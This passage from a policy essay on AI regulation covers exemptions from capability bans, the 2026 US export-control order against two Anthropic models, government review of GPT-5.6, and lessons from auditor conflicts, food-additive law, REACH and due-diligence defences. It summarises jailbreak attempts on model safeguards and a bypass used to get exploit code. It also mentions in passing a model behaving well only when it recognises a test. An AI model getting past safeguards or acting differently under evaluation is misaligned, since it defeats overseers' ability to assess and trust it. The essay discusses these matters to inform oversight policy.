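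The last requirement is that the developer loses the exemption when an important assumption fails. OpenAI has begun to apply a similar idea to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run of the kind that preceded the July attack. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on these guidelines for a Chinese financial news site, describes a dissent report in which someone from another team looks for holes in the case. Any senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause all related runs if a new finding might invalidate the case.

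OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In June, staff let the test continue while it was unclear what the alert meant. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as an exemption would, but OpenAI can still change or waive it.

When granting an exemption, the official would set comparable conditions in advance. For example, the company in the opening case might have to suspend the model's attack functions if an expert tester got past the filters in less than 40 hours, or if the company could not account for every copy of the weights. It could restore the functions after showing that it had fixed the problem. Suspending only those functions would let hospitals keep using the rest of the model.

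Automatic suspension could discourage a company from looking for failures. To counter this, the law would have to make missing tests and late reports grounds for losing the whole exemption, while a company that found and promptly reported a weakness would lose only the affected function. Even then, the threat works only if officials can discover failures that the company missed or concealed.

Open weights cannot meet this last requirement, because nobody can recall them. The original evidence would have to remain valid for as long as anyone kept a copy of the weights.

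## Who should judge the evidence

No US official has standing power to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model above a capability threshold. But in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in effect made that decision about two of Anthropic's models. He used export-control law, which the government had never before applied to an AI model in this way, and published no test for the company to pass.

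### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 had the stricter set and was for the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters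 story in the Miami Herald.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. From then on, the company needed a Commerce Department licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

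The government gave its reasons piecemeal. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would gain access to the models. He did not say what he had learned about the models or their safeguards that made him act that week, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Unnamed officials gave other reasons. One, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

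Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

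Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the bypass as Amazon demonstrated it. It is weaker evidence about what foreign intelligence services, which Lutnick said he feared, could do with more time, because a technique that unblocks one task may help an attacker unblock others.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He allowed organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. On 30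 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had undertaken to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

### What Anthropic proved, and to whom

Anthropic formally bore the burden of proof, as it would under a ban with an exemption, because it could have no foreign users without a licence. But nobody had told the company how low the risk had to be.

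Anthropic's main technical evidence was a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests. According to the company, the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. This showed that Anthropic had repaired one known fault, but it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and a weaker model then answered them. Lutnick did not publish how he had weighed that drawback, or whether he would have accepted a block rate of 95 per cent. On the day he withdrew the controls, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

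It is also unclear whose expert judgement the order relied on. In July, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When they pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick acted. They may still have judged the risk too high, since strong safeguards can fail against a strong enough attacker, but an outsider can't tell without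 CAISI's results.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five Democratic senators asked for the missing rules on how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and on how a company can rebut the evidence and appeal. They also argued that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict whether an American one will still be available next month.

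A published test could start from the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two. But the companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so an agency would have to decide for itself what score justifies stopping a model.

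### Why this was not a capability ban

Lutnick's order, unlike a capability ban, covered only foreigners' use of two named products from one company. A suspected weakness in Fable 5's safeguards reportedly prompted it, and the fix Anthropic has described was a separate filter. As far as the company has disclosed, the underlying model had the same capabilities on 1 July as on 12 June, so a law based only on capability would have treated it the same way on both dates.

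The order was closer to a licence requirement that good enough safeguards could satisfy, but that description does not fit all the reasons officials gave. If the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, then the problem was the model's capability, and Anthropic's safety practice could not have solved it.

The episode is therefore limited evidence about exemptions. It shows that a developer can improve a safeguard and get a restriction lifted in 18 days, but not that the restriction was lifted because of the improvement.

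### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that they intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's own tests had put Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, below the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Officials were apparently comparing Sol with Mythos, a rival's product, and they did not publish how they measured the similarity.

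OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. It sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman accepted this arrangement but told staff in a memo, first reported by The Information, that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer networks.

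One reason to let officials check a customer list is that they may know that an ordinary-looking firm works for a hostile state. But a government that chooses customers can also reward its friends. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that without published criteria or an appeal process, a company harmed by a decision has no legal recourse.

OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), citing President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which sets up voluntary reviews and rules out compulsory licensing. A company would therefore struggle to appeal against a refusal, since the government could say it never made one. Although review is voluntary, OpenAI may not have felt free to decline it two weeks after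 the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). The next developer therefore could not use them to learn what officials expect. The government also reviewed Astra before its release in September, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

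### Five possible judges

An exemption law could give the decision to an agency, a court, a licensed verifier or the developer itself. It could also let the developer release the model and have a jury judge the developer's conduct if harm occurs.

| Judge | Expertise | Speed | Access to evidence | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Strong on attackers; on models, limited by its budget | Hours to weeks | Secret intelligence, plus whatever the law makes developers hand over | High from political leaders, and through them from companies |
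| Court | Little technical knowledge, but practised at testing disputed claims | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | What the parties submit or the judge orders them to produce | Low for federal judges, who have life tenure |
| Licensed verifier | High if it can hire specialists | Weeks, or less if its staff work inside the company | Whatever its licence or contract guarantees | High if the developer chooses and pays it |
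| Developer | Highest on its own model | Immediate | Almost complete, apart from secret intelligence | Highest, from investors and competitors |
| Jury after the harm | Little; it relies on expert witnesses | Years | Internal documents and the facts of the disaster | Low from companies, though sympathy for victims may sway it |

An agency seems the natural judge of threats from foreign states, but the June order shows how politics can taint its decisions. Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This dispute may not have influenced Lutnick, but without a published test he could not easily show that, and nobody could check whether officials were treating a friendlier company more gently. He also needed few people to agree before he acted. The State,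 Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export-licence applications, but Kessler said that a letter of this kind did not need their approval. A law could require technical staff to publish their findings, leaving out any secrets, before a political appointee decides. An appointee who overruled them would then have to explain why.

A court is more independent, but it may decide a different question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why that argument was serious. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which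 suggests that it lacked that power. A judge could settle this without understanding jailbreaks, and the ruling would not show whether Fable 5 was safe. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued.

Judges are therefore probably better at reviewing an exemption decision than at making it. They can check whether the official applied the published test, heard the developer and had evidence for the conclusion. Requiring a judge to decide first, as Anthropic's draft bill does, may also be too slow when criminals are already using a model. An exemption application is less urgent, because the model stays off the market while the application is pending.

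The developer knows its model best and can respond fastest. But when the June order arrived, Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong reason to see a bypass as minor, whether or not it is, though this one may have been. Developers should have to produce the evidence, and to stop a release when their own tests go badly, but the law would achieve little if it also let them grant themselves the exemption.

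Although a jury judges the evidence only after harm has occurred, the threat of a trial in which company emails become public should discourage a developer from hiding bad results in its application. However, jurors who know that a disaster happened may underestimate how unlikely it seemed beforehand.

Legislators could have the developer write the safety case, a verifier test it, an agency decide and a court hear appeals. An agency with a small technical staff would rely heavily on the verifier's report, so the soundness of its decisions would depend largely on whether the verifier could write an unfavourable report without risking its own business.

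### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors depend on the companies they inspect. In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants, randomly assigning about half to a reformed system and leaving the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

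In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the plants for work or pay. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in that group reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the reformed one, so the false reports cannot all have come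 from a few dishonest firms.

The particulate figures show that a clean audit was weak evidence of compliance under the old system. Even if auditors never reported a compliant plant as over the limit, they passed 52 of every 59 offending plants, or 88 per cent. A compliant plant was then only 1.13 times as likely to pass as an offending one. An official who relied on those reports to grant exemptions would have done little better than one who approved every plant.

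If the 80 per cent reduction applied equally to particulates, about 18 per cent of offending plants would pass under the reformed system, and the ratio would rise to about 5.7. That is a great improvement, but in the earlier example of a trillion-dollar disaster, an exemption had to reach a ratio of 53 to be better than a ban. A scheme like that needs very good tests as well as honest auditors.

### Verifiers paid by AI developers

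AI verifiers would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors if developers chose and paid them. Perhaps half a dozen developers have frontier models, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. Verifiers may also hope to sell a developer other services, and their staff may hope to work there. This doesn't show that AI verifiers would misreport as often as Gujarat's auditors did. They may have more to lose, because a missed danger could become world news, whereas a false smoke reading may never be discovered.

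An auditor also has more room to be lenient when judging safeguards than when measuring smoke. A particulate reading is either above or below the limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. Someone verifying safeguards decides which attacks to try, how long to continue and whether a partial success counts, and so can produce a favourable report without stating anything false.

Audit arrangements adopted in 2026 leave most of this conflict in place. Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, but it appears to let the developer select and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. Requiring auditors to be independent does not remove their interest in being hired again. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and lets people report misconduct by those enrolled. A registry makes auditors easier to identify and discipline, but it doesn't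 change who hires them. Complaints are also a weaker check than Gujarat's random rechecks, because the developer and the auditor are most likely to know about a lenient audit, and neither has much reason to report it.

Developers commit to less under the White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord's announced terms include none of the trial's remedies, and neither do the main provisions of SB 315. AB 1405 has at most a partial substitute for one of those remedies.

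Legislators could add the remedies without creating a large new agency. Developers could pay into a fund, which a regulator would use to pay verifiers a fixed fee. The regulator would assign verifiers at random from a licensed pool, and CAISI could then repeat a sample of their tests. Two competent teams may find different weaknesses, so the rechecks would need to include a test with a known answer. For example, the regulator could secretly weaken a filter in a copy of the system, give that copy to the verifier, and see whether the verifier found the fault.

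Duflo and her colleagues tested their changes together, so their trial does not show how much each one contributed. Legislators who copied only the cheapest change could not be sure of getting the same result. Random assignment may also help less with AI than it did in Gujarat. Because there are so few frontier developers, a verifier that displeases one company this year may well audit it again next year or ask it for other work.

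## How bans with and without exemptions have worked in other fields

Since 1958 American law has forbidden food additives that cause cancer, however small the dose. EU law forbids certain dangerous chemicals unless a company proves that its use is justified. British and Canadian law lets companies charged with some offences argue in their defence that they took proper precautions. These rules have been in force long enough for us to see what mistakes each kind of rule produces, whether exemptions became routine, and whether companies grew more careful.

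### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause is named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who led an inquiry into chemicals in food. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, or that other suitable tests show to be carcinogenic. The ban applies however small the dose, and the FDA may not weigh an additive's benefits against its risks. Congress added a matching clause for colourings in 1960.

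Toxicologists later learned to estimate the risk from a given dose, and regulators tried to use the estimates to excuse trivial risks, but the courts stopped them. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) concerned two dyes for cosmetics and medicines. The FDA estimated that one of them, Orange No. 17, posed a lifetime cancer risk of no more than 1 in 19 billion. At that rate, lifetime use by all 240 million Americans of the time would have caused about 0.013 expected extra cancers. A federal appeals court accepted that the risk was trivial but held that the clause allowed no exception.

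*Les v. Reilly* concerned four pesticides that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed in food before anyone had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 the EPA found that they did, but it kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. The court ruled in 1992 that this violated the clause, according to ELR's case summary, *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

The law on pesticides was inconsistent as well as strict. The EPA set residue limits for raw crops under another section, which let it consider benefits. Processed food could contain the same residue up to the raw-crop limit, so the clause applied only if processing concentrated the residue above that limit. A pesticide could be legal on fresh tomatoes and illegal in tomato paste. The clause could also keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. In August 1996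 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, as AgGateway's *Delaney amendment* records. The EPA must now find a reasonable certainty that a residue will do no harm in both raw and processed food.

The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew permission for Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, "as a matter of law". Male rats had developed cancer after high doses, through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and the agency said the available science did not support claims of a danger to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers until 18 January 2028. In 2018 the FDA had banned six synthetic flavours in the same way. *Food Additive Reform*, by Armstrong and Dunaif, describes how the agency first went to great lengths to show that the flavours posed no risk to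 public health. The same chemicals remain legal where they occur naturally, such as in basil, peppermint and coffee.

Food law has also been too lenient, which was a much worse mistake. Until 2015 the FDA accepted partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, as "generally recognised as safe", so they did not count as additives. Government scientists estimated that removing them could prevent several thousand deaths from heart disease a year. The Delaney Clause did not apply to them because it covers only cancer. A ban on one hazard gives no protection against others, so an AI law that listed only cyberattacks and biological weapons would leave other dangers uncovered.

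### How a ban without exemptions bends

The FDA had no power to grant exemptions, but it could still delay enforcing the ban. In 1990 it ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics and skin medicines because the dye caused cancer in rats. The dye stayed in food for another 35 years, and the FDA acted only after campaigners petitioned it in 2022. Supporters of an absolute AI ban fear that officials would give exemptions to companies that press for them, but officials who cannot grant exemptions can still leave a ban unenforced.

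Officials also limited the ban by reading its definitions narrowly. In 1982 the FDA announced that the clause applied only if an additive as a whole caused cancer in tests. If only an impurity in the additive caused cancer, the agency would estimate the risk and might accept it. Two years later a federal appeals court upheld this approach for Green No. 5, a dye with traces of a carcinogen. A developer facing an AI ban might similarly argue that the dangerous capability belongs to a tool that customers connect to its model.

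Congress itself made an exception when the clause threatened a popular product. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after tests linked it to cancer in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within months Congress passed a law keeping saccharin on sale with a warning label. Congress extended the law several times and dropped the label in 2000, after government scientists concluded that the rats' cancers came from a mechanism that does not occur in people.

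The Delaney Clause's bans lasted for products that manufacturers could replace, such as a red dye, but not for saccharin and pesticides, which millions of consumers and farmers wanted to keep. A frontier model already in wide use would probably have as many defenders as saccharin did. A ban is more likely to last if it takes effect before anyone depends on the product.

It is hard to tell whether the clause improved practice, because the FDA would have no record of any carcinogens that companies abandoned without applying to use them. But the clause rewards companies only for replacing a substance, not for using less of it or limiting who is exposed to it.

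### Authorisation under REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, bans the use of some chemicals unless a company proves that it should be allowed to use them. The EU first identifies a chemical as a "substance of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer, harms fertility, or persists in the environment and builds up in living things. The European Commission may then place it on the authorisation list with a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without an authorisation, except for some exempt uses.

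An applicant can take one of two routes. Under the adequate control route, it shows that exposure stays below a level that scientists consider safe, and the Commission must then authorise the use. Under the socio-economic route, it shows that the benefits of the use outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists, and the Commission can then choose whether to authorise the use.

The adequate control route requires a safe exposure level, and some substances have none. For many carcinogens, scientists assume that even a tiny dose adds a little risk. The route is also closed to substances that persist and accumulate, since low emissions can add up over the years. Good controls alone are therefore never enough for the most worrying chemicals, and the applicant must also show that society needs the substance. The FRONTIER Act would likewise have verifiers weigh a model's benefits against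 its risks, but it doesn't require anyone to consider alternatives. Legislators could add a requirement to check whether a weaker model would do the same job.

Authorisation seems to have become routine for companies that applied. The European Chemicals Agency's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) counted 213 applications and 288 Commission decisions by December 2020, but did not separate grants from refusals. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the Commission has said its expert committees gave positive opinions on almost all the applications processed so far. There have been some refusals and withdrawals, and the trade publication CDX gives lead chromate as an example.

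A high approval rate does not prove that the committees were lenient. An application costs close to €200,000 per use on average, which may deter companies with weak cases. The committees also recommended extra safety measures or monitoring in 52 per cent of their opinions, and on average they proposed review dates 2.7 years earlier than applicants wanted.

### Delay and the chromium judgment

The law gives the Commission three months to draft a decision after it receives the committees' opinions. The Commission took 14.5 months on average. Some cases took up to 54 months from the opinions to a final decision, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*. The Commission blamed the large number of applications, disagreements among member states and the need to study new court rulings. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration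 in EU institutions, did not accept these reasons.

A company that applies by the deadline can keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so delay benefits the company even though it formally bears the burden of proof. The first check on an application covers only whether "all the boxes have been ticked", so a company could gain years of use from a weak application. The European Ombudsman inspected 12 files and found that serious doubts about the evidence had persisted for a long time in some of them. She wanted the Commission to reject such applications promptly.

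A ban on releasing new AI models would avoid this flaw, since a model would stay off the market while its application was pending. But if developers could keep selling models that were already on the market when the ban began, they would have little reason to help officials finish reviewing them.

Chromium trioxide, which is used to give metal a hard, corrosion-resistant coating, causes cancer. In December 2020 the European Commission authorised a group of suppliers to sell it for several broad uses, including surface treatment for the aerospace, car and construction industries. The European Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled most of what Parliament had challenged. According to a Danish case report, *MRF 2023.94* (2023), the Commission had weighed benefits against risks using an inadequate risk assessment and deficient information about alternatives.

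The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that applicants must now describe a use precisely enough for officials to compare it with alternatives. A reference to "various items" is too vague. Applicants must also justify the level of performance they say they need. Their exposure data must represent every site the application covers, or they must show that conditions at the unmeasured sites are sufficiently similar. The Commission checked its pending applications against the judgment and found 12 that did not meet these requirements, mostly because they had not justified the performance they claimed to need.

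The Court kept the authorisation in effect for a year so that the use would not go unregulated, but the Commission did not replace it in time. From 20 April 2024, companies covered by the original application could go on using chromium trioxide as if the Commission had never decided. The conditions in the annulled authorisation no longer bound them, so workers lost legal protection as a result of Parliament's successful challenge. To avoid this, an AI law would need to state that the ban applies again as soon as a court annuls an exemption. The developer could then switch off access to a hosted model, but could not recall open weights that people had already downloaded.

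The case also came from Parliament rather than from an applicant. A developer will appeal if officials refuse an exemption, but nobody inside the process has a motive to challenge one they wrongly grant. Legislators would have to give outsiders the right to challenge exemptions and enough access to the evidence to do so.

### Whether REACH changed what companies did

The evidence of improvement is better under REACH than under the Delaney Clause. ECHA looked at the first 24 authorisations to come up for review. The companies had originally applied to use 19,000 tonnes of the substances a year. At review they asked for 600 or 900 tonnes (ECHA gives both figures), which is at least 95 per cent less.

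Other figures make the system look more effective. By 2022 companies had not applied to use 25 of the 59 listed substances. This is weak evidence that the threat of a ban drove those substances out, because only five of them had been registered in 2010, according to ECHA's *Changes of market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022), and companies may never have used much of the rest. For the other 34 substances, the volume on the market fell by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2021, though the agency concedes that it could not show that authorisation caused this. A Swedish comparison is more convincing. Five years after a substance went on the list, Swedish firms had cut their annual use of it by about 40 per cent relative to similarly dangerous substances that needed no authorisation. A fall in use does not show that the replacements were safer.

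If the Swedish result holds elsewhere, the burden of proof had much of its effect before officials read any applications, because companies looked for substitutes to avoid applying. An AI developer has no such simple substitute if customers are paying for the banned capability itself, though it might sell a model with that capability removed.

In 2020 the European Commission promised a full revision of REACH, but it dropped the plan on 27 April 2026. Changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be planned, according to *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), a law firm's analysis in National Law Review. For hexavalent chromium, however, the EU is abandoning individual exemptions. It has extended 88 existing authorisations and expects to replace the authorisation system for these substances by the end of 2028, according to the Czech trade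 site Průmyslová ekologie's *Evropská komise prodloužila platnost stávajících povolení k používání látek obsahujících šestimocný chrom* (2026).

The replacement would be a restriction, which sets a single rule for every user. The chemicals agency has proposed to ban these chromium compounds except in listed uses that keep workers' exposure and emissions below set limits. The Commission told the Ombudsman that restrictions may be less burdensome because nobody has to apply. Officials could not keep up with case-by-case decisions, so they have turned to a rule written in advance, which they can write for chromium because they know to measure exposure and emissions.

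### Due diligence in Canada and Britain

*R v Sault Ste Marie*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 1978, concerned a city in Ontario that had hired a contractor to dispose of its waste, which polluted a creek and a river. Prosecutors can rarely prove that a city meant to pollute, but it seemed unjust to convict a city that had done everything it reasonably could. The Court ruled that for offences of this kind, the prosecution must prove that the pollution happened, and the accused escapes conviction if it proves that it took all reasonable care. An organisation does this by showing that it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work.

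Justice Brian Dickson, who wrote the judgment, doubted that removing the defence would make people more careful, because those who already take every reasonable precaution have little reason to take another if care won't protect them from conviction. He also thought it fair for the accused to bear the burden of proof, because it usually knows best what it did to avoid the harm. His argument leaves out that a company held liable even for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented may reduce or stop the dangerous activity, which is what supporters of an AI ban want.

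Section 21 of Britain's Food Safety Act 1990 gives food businesses a similar defence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A shop can meet this test more easily when it sells another company's brand than when it sells food under its own name. Supermarkets with own-brand ranges therefore had a strong reason to inspect their suppliers, and in 1998 the British Retail Consortium published a common standard for doing so. *Incentive structures for food safety and quality assurance* (Hobbs, Fearne and Spriggs, 2002) links the spread of such controls in Britain to the 1990 Act.

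These audits missed a large fraud. In January 2013 Irish officials reported horse DNA in beef burgers from several supermarkets, and horse meat made up 29 per cent of the beef content in one Tesco burger. In 2014 Chris Elliott's review for the British government recommended more unannounced audits. A supplier that knows when the auditor is coming can prepare, much as a model that recognises a test can behave well during it.

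### Adequate procedures and the Skansen case

The UK Bribery Act 2010 makes a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it. The company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Government guidance gives six principles for these procedures, which include assessing the risk, training staff and checking that the procedures work.

Companies have seldom tested the defence in court, because most cases end in a guilty plea or a settlement. The first contested trial, in February 2018, involved Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees. Its managing director had paid bribes to win office contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped a further one and reported the matter to the police. The company argued that a small firm did not need an elaborate policy, and pointed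 to its honest culture, its financial controls and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts. The jury convicted Skansen, but the judge imposed no punishment because the company was by then dormant and had no money.

Juries do not give reasons, so other companies learned little about what would have been adequate. Prosecutors also charged the company even though its new management had found and reported the bribery. An AI developer that expected the same treatment might hesitate to report a failure of its safeguards.

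The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 uses the softer word "reasonable" instead of "adequate", which addresses an old complaint that nobody can call procedures adequate once they have failed to stop a bribe. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been liable if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures or could reasonably do without them. An organisation counts as large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. Skansen would have been far too small for the offence to apply.

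### Whether the defence rewards paperwork

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec criticises American courts and prosecutors for treating companies more leniently if they have programmes to prevent misconduct. She argues that outsiders can see a code of conduct, a training course and a telephone line for complaints, but cannot easily tell whether they work. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt these measures even if they don't change anyone's behaviour. In her view, the law then deters misconduct too little, and companies waste money on programmes that are only for show. She adds that the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes profit from the arrangement and help to shape it.

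*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) found no sign that large American companies with fuller ethics programmes broke workplace safety law less often. Airbus had written anti-bribery policies while people acting for it paid or offered bribes in several countries, and in 2020 it agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to authorities in France, Britain and the United States. In Gujarat, too, most of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit had passed their audits.

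Skansen shows that a company without the paperwork is likely to lose, but it leaves open whether the paperwork would have been enough, so it does not really support Krawiec. American sentencing figures count somewhat against her, because judges evidently did not accept compliance programmes easily. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that federal courts had sentenced 4,946 organisations over 30 years and had reduced the culpability score of only 11 for an effective compliance programme. But the count would leave out any cases that prosecutors dropped or settled, and they may have done so for companies with convincing programmes.

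In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. The factories were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. So such promises can lead to real improvement, mainly in companies that already behave fairly well and know that someone will check.

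The conditions of a defence therefore matter a great deal. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect a developer partly because it had published safety reports, and Krawiec's argument applies fully to that condition. A defence that required results from surprise tests would be harder to satisfy with documents. The same is true of an exemption, because an official who reads a safety case before release can mistake documents for actual safety practice as easily as a court can afterwards.

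### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators in these fields know far more about harm than AI regulators do. The EU's risk assessors estimate from studies of exposed workers that breathing one microgram of hexavalent chromium per cubic metre of air throughout a 40-year working life causes about four extra lung cancers per 1,000 people. The Commission can weigh that figure against the value of chrome plating. An AI regulator has no comparable figure for the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, so weighing benefits and risks as REACH does would depend mostly on judgement. Congress was in a similar position in 1958, when nobody could name a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that was a good reason for a flat ban. The clause then stayed the same even as the science improved. The same could happen with a flat ban on AI unless Congress had to review it.

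Chemicals also stay the same. Regulators first listed Red No. 3 in 1907, according to Akin Gump's *In Waning Days of the Current Administration* (2025), and rat studies from decades ago still applied to the dye when the FDA banned it in 2025. A test of an AI model can become outdated when somebody connects the model to better software. New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6, so a regulator as slow as the Commission would still be drafting its first decision on a model when the applicant had moved on to a newer one. Officials could approve updates in batches, but the chromium judgment shows the risk of covering too many different things with one approval.

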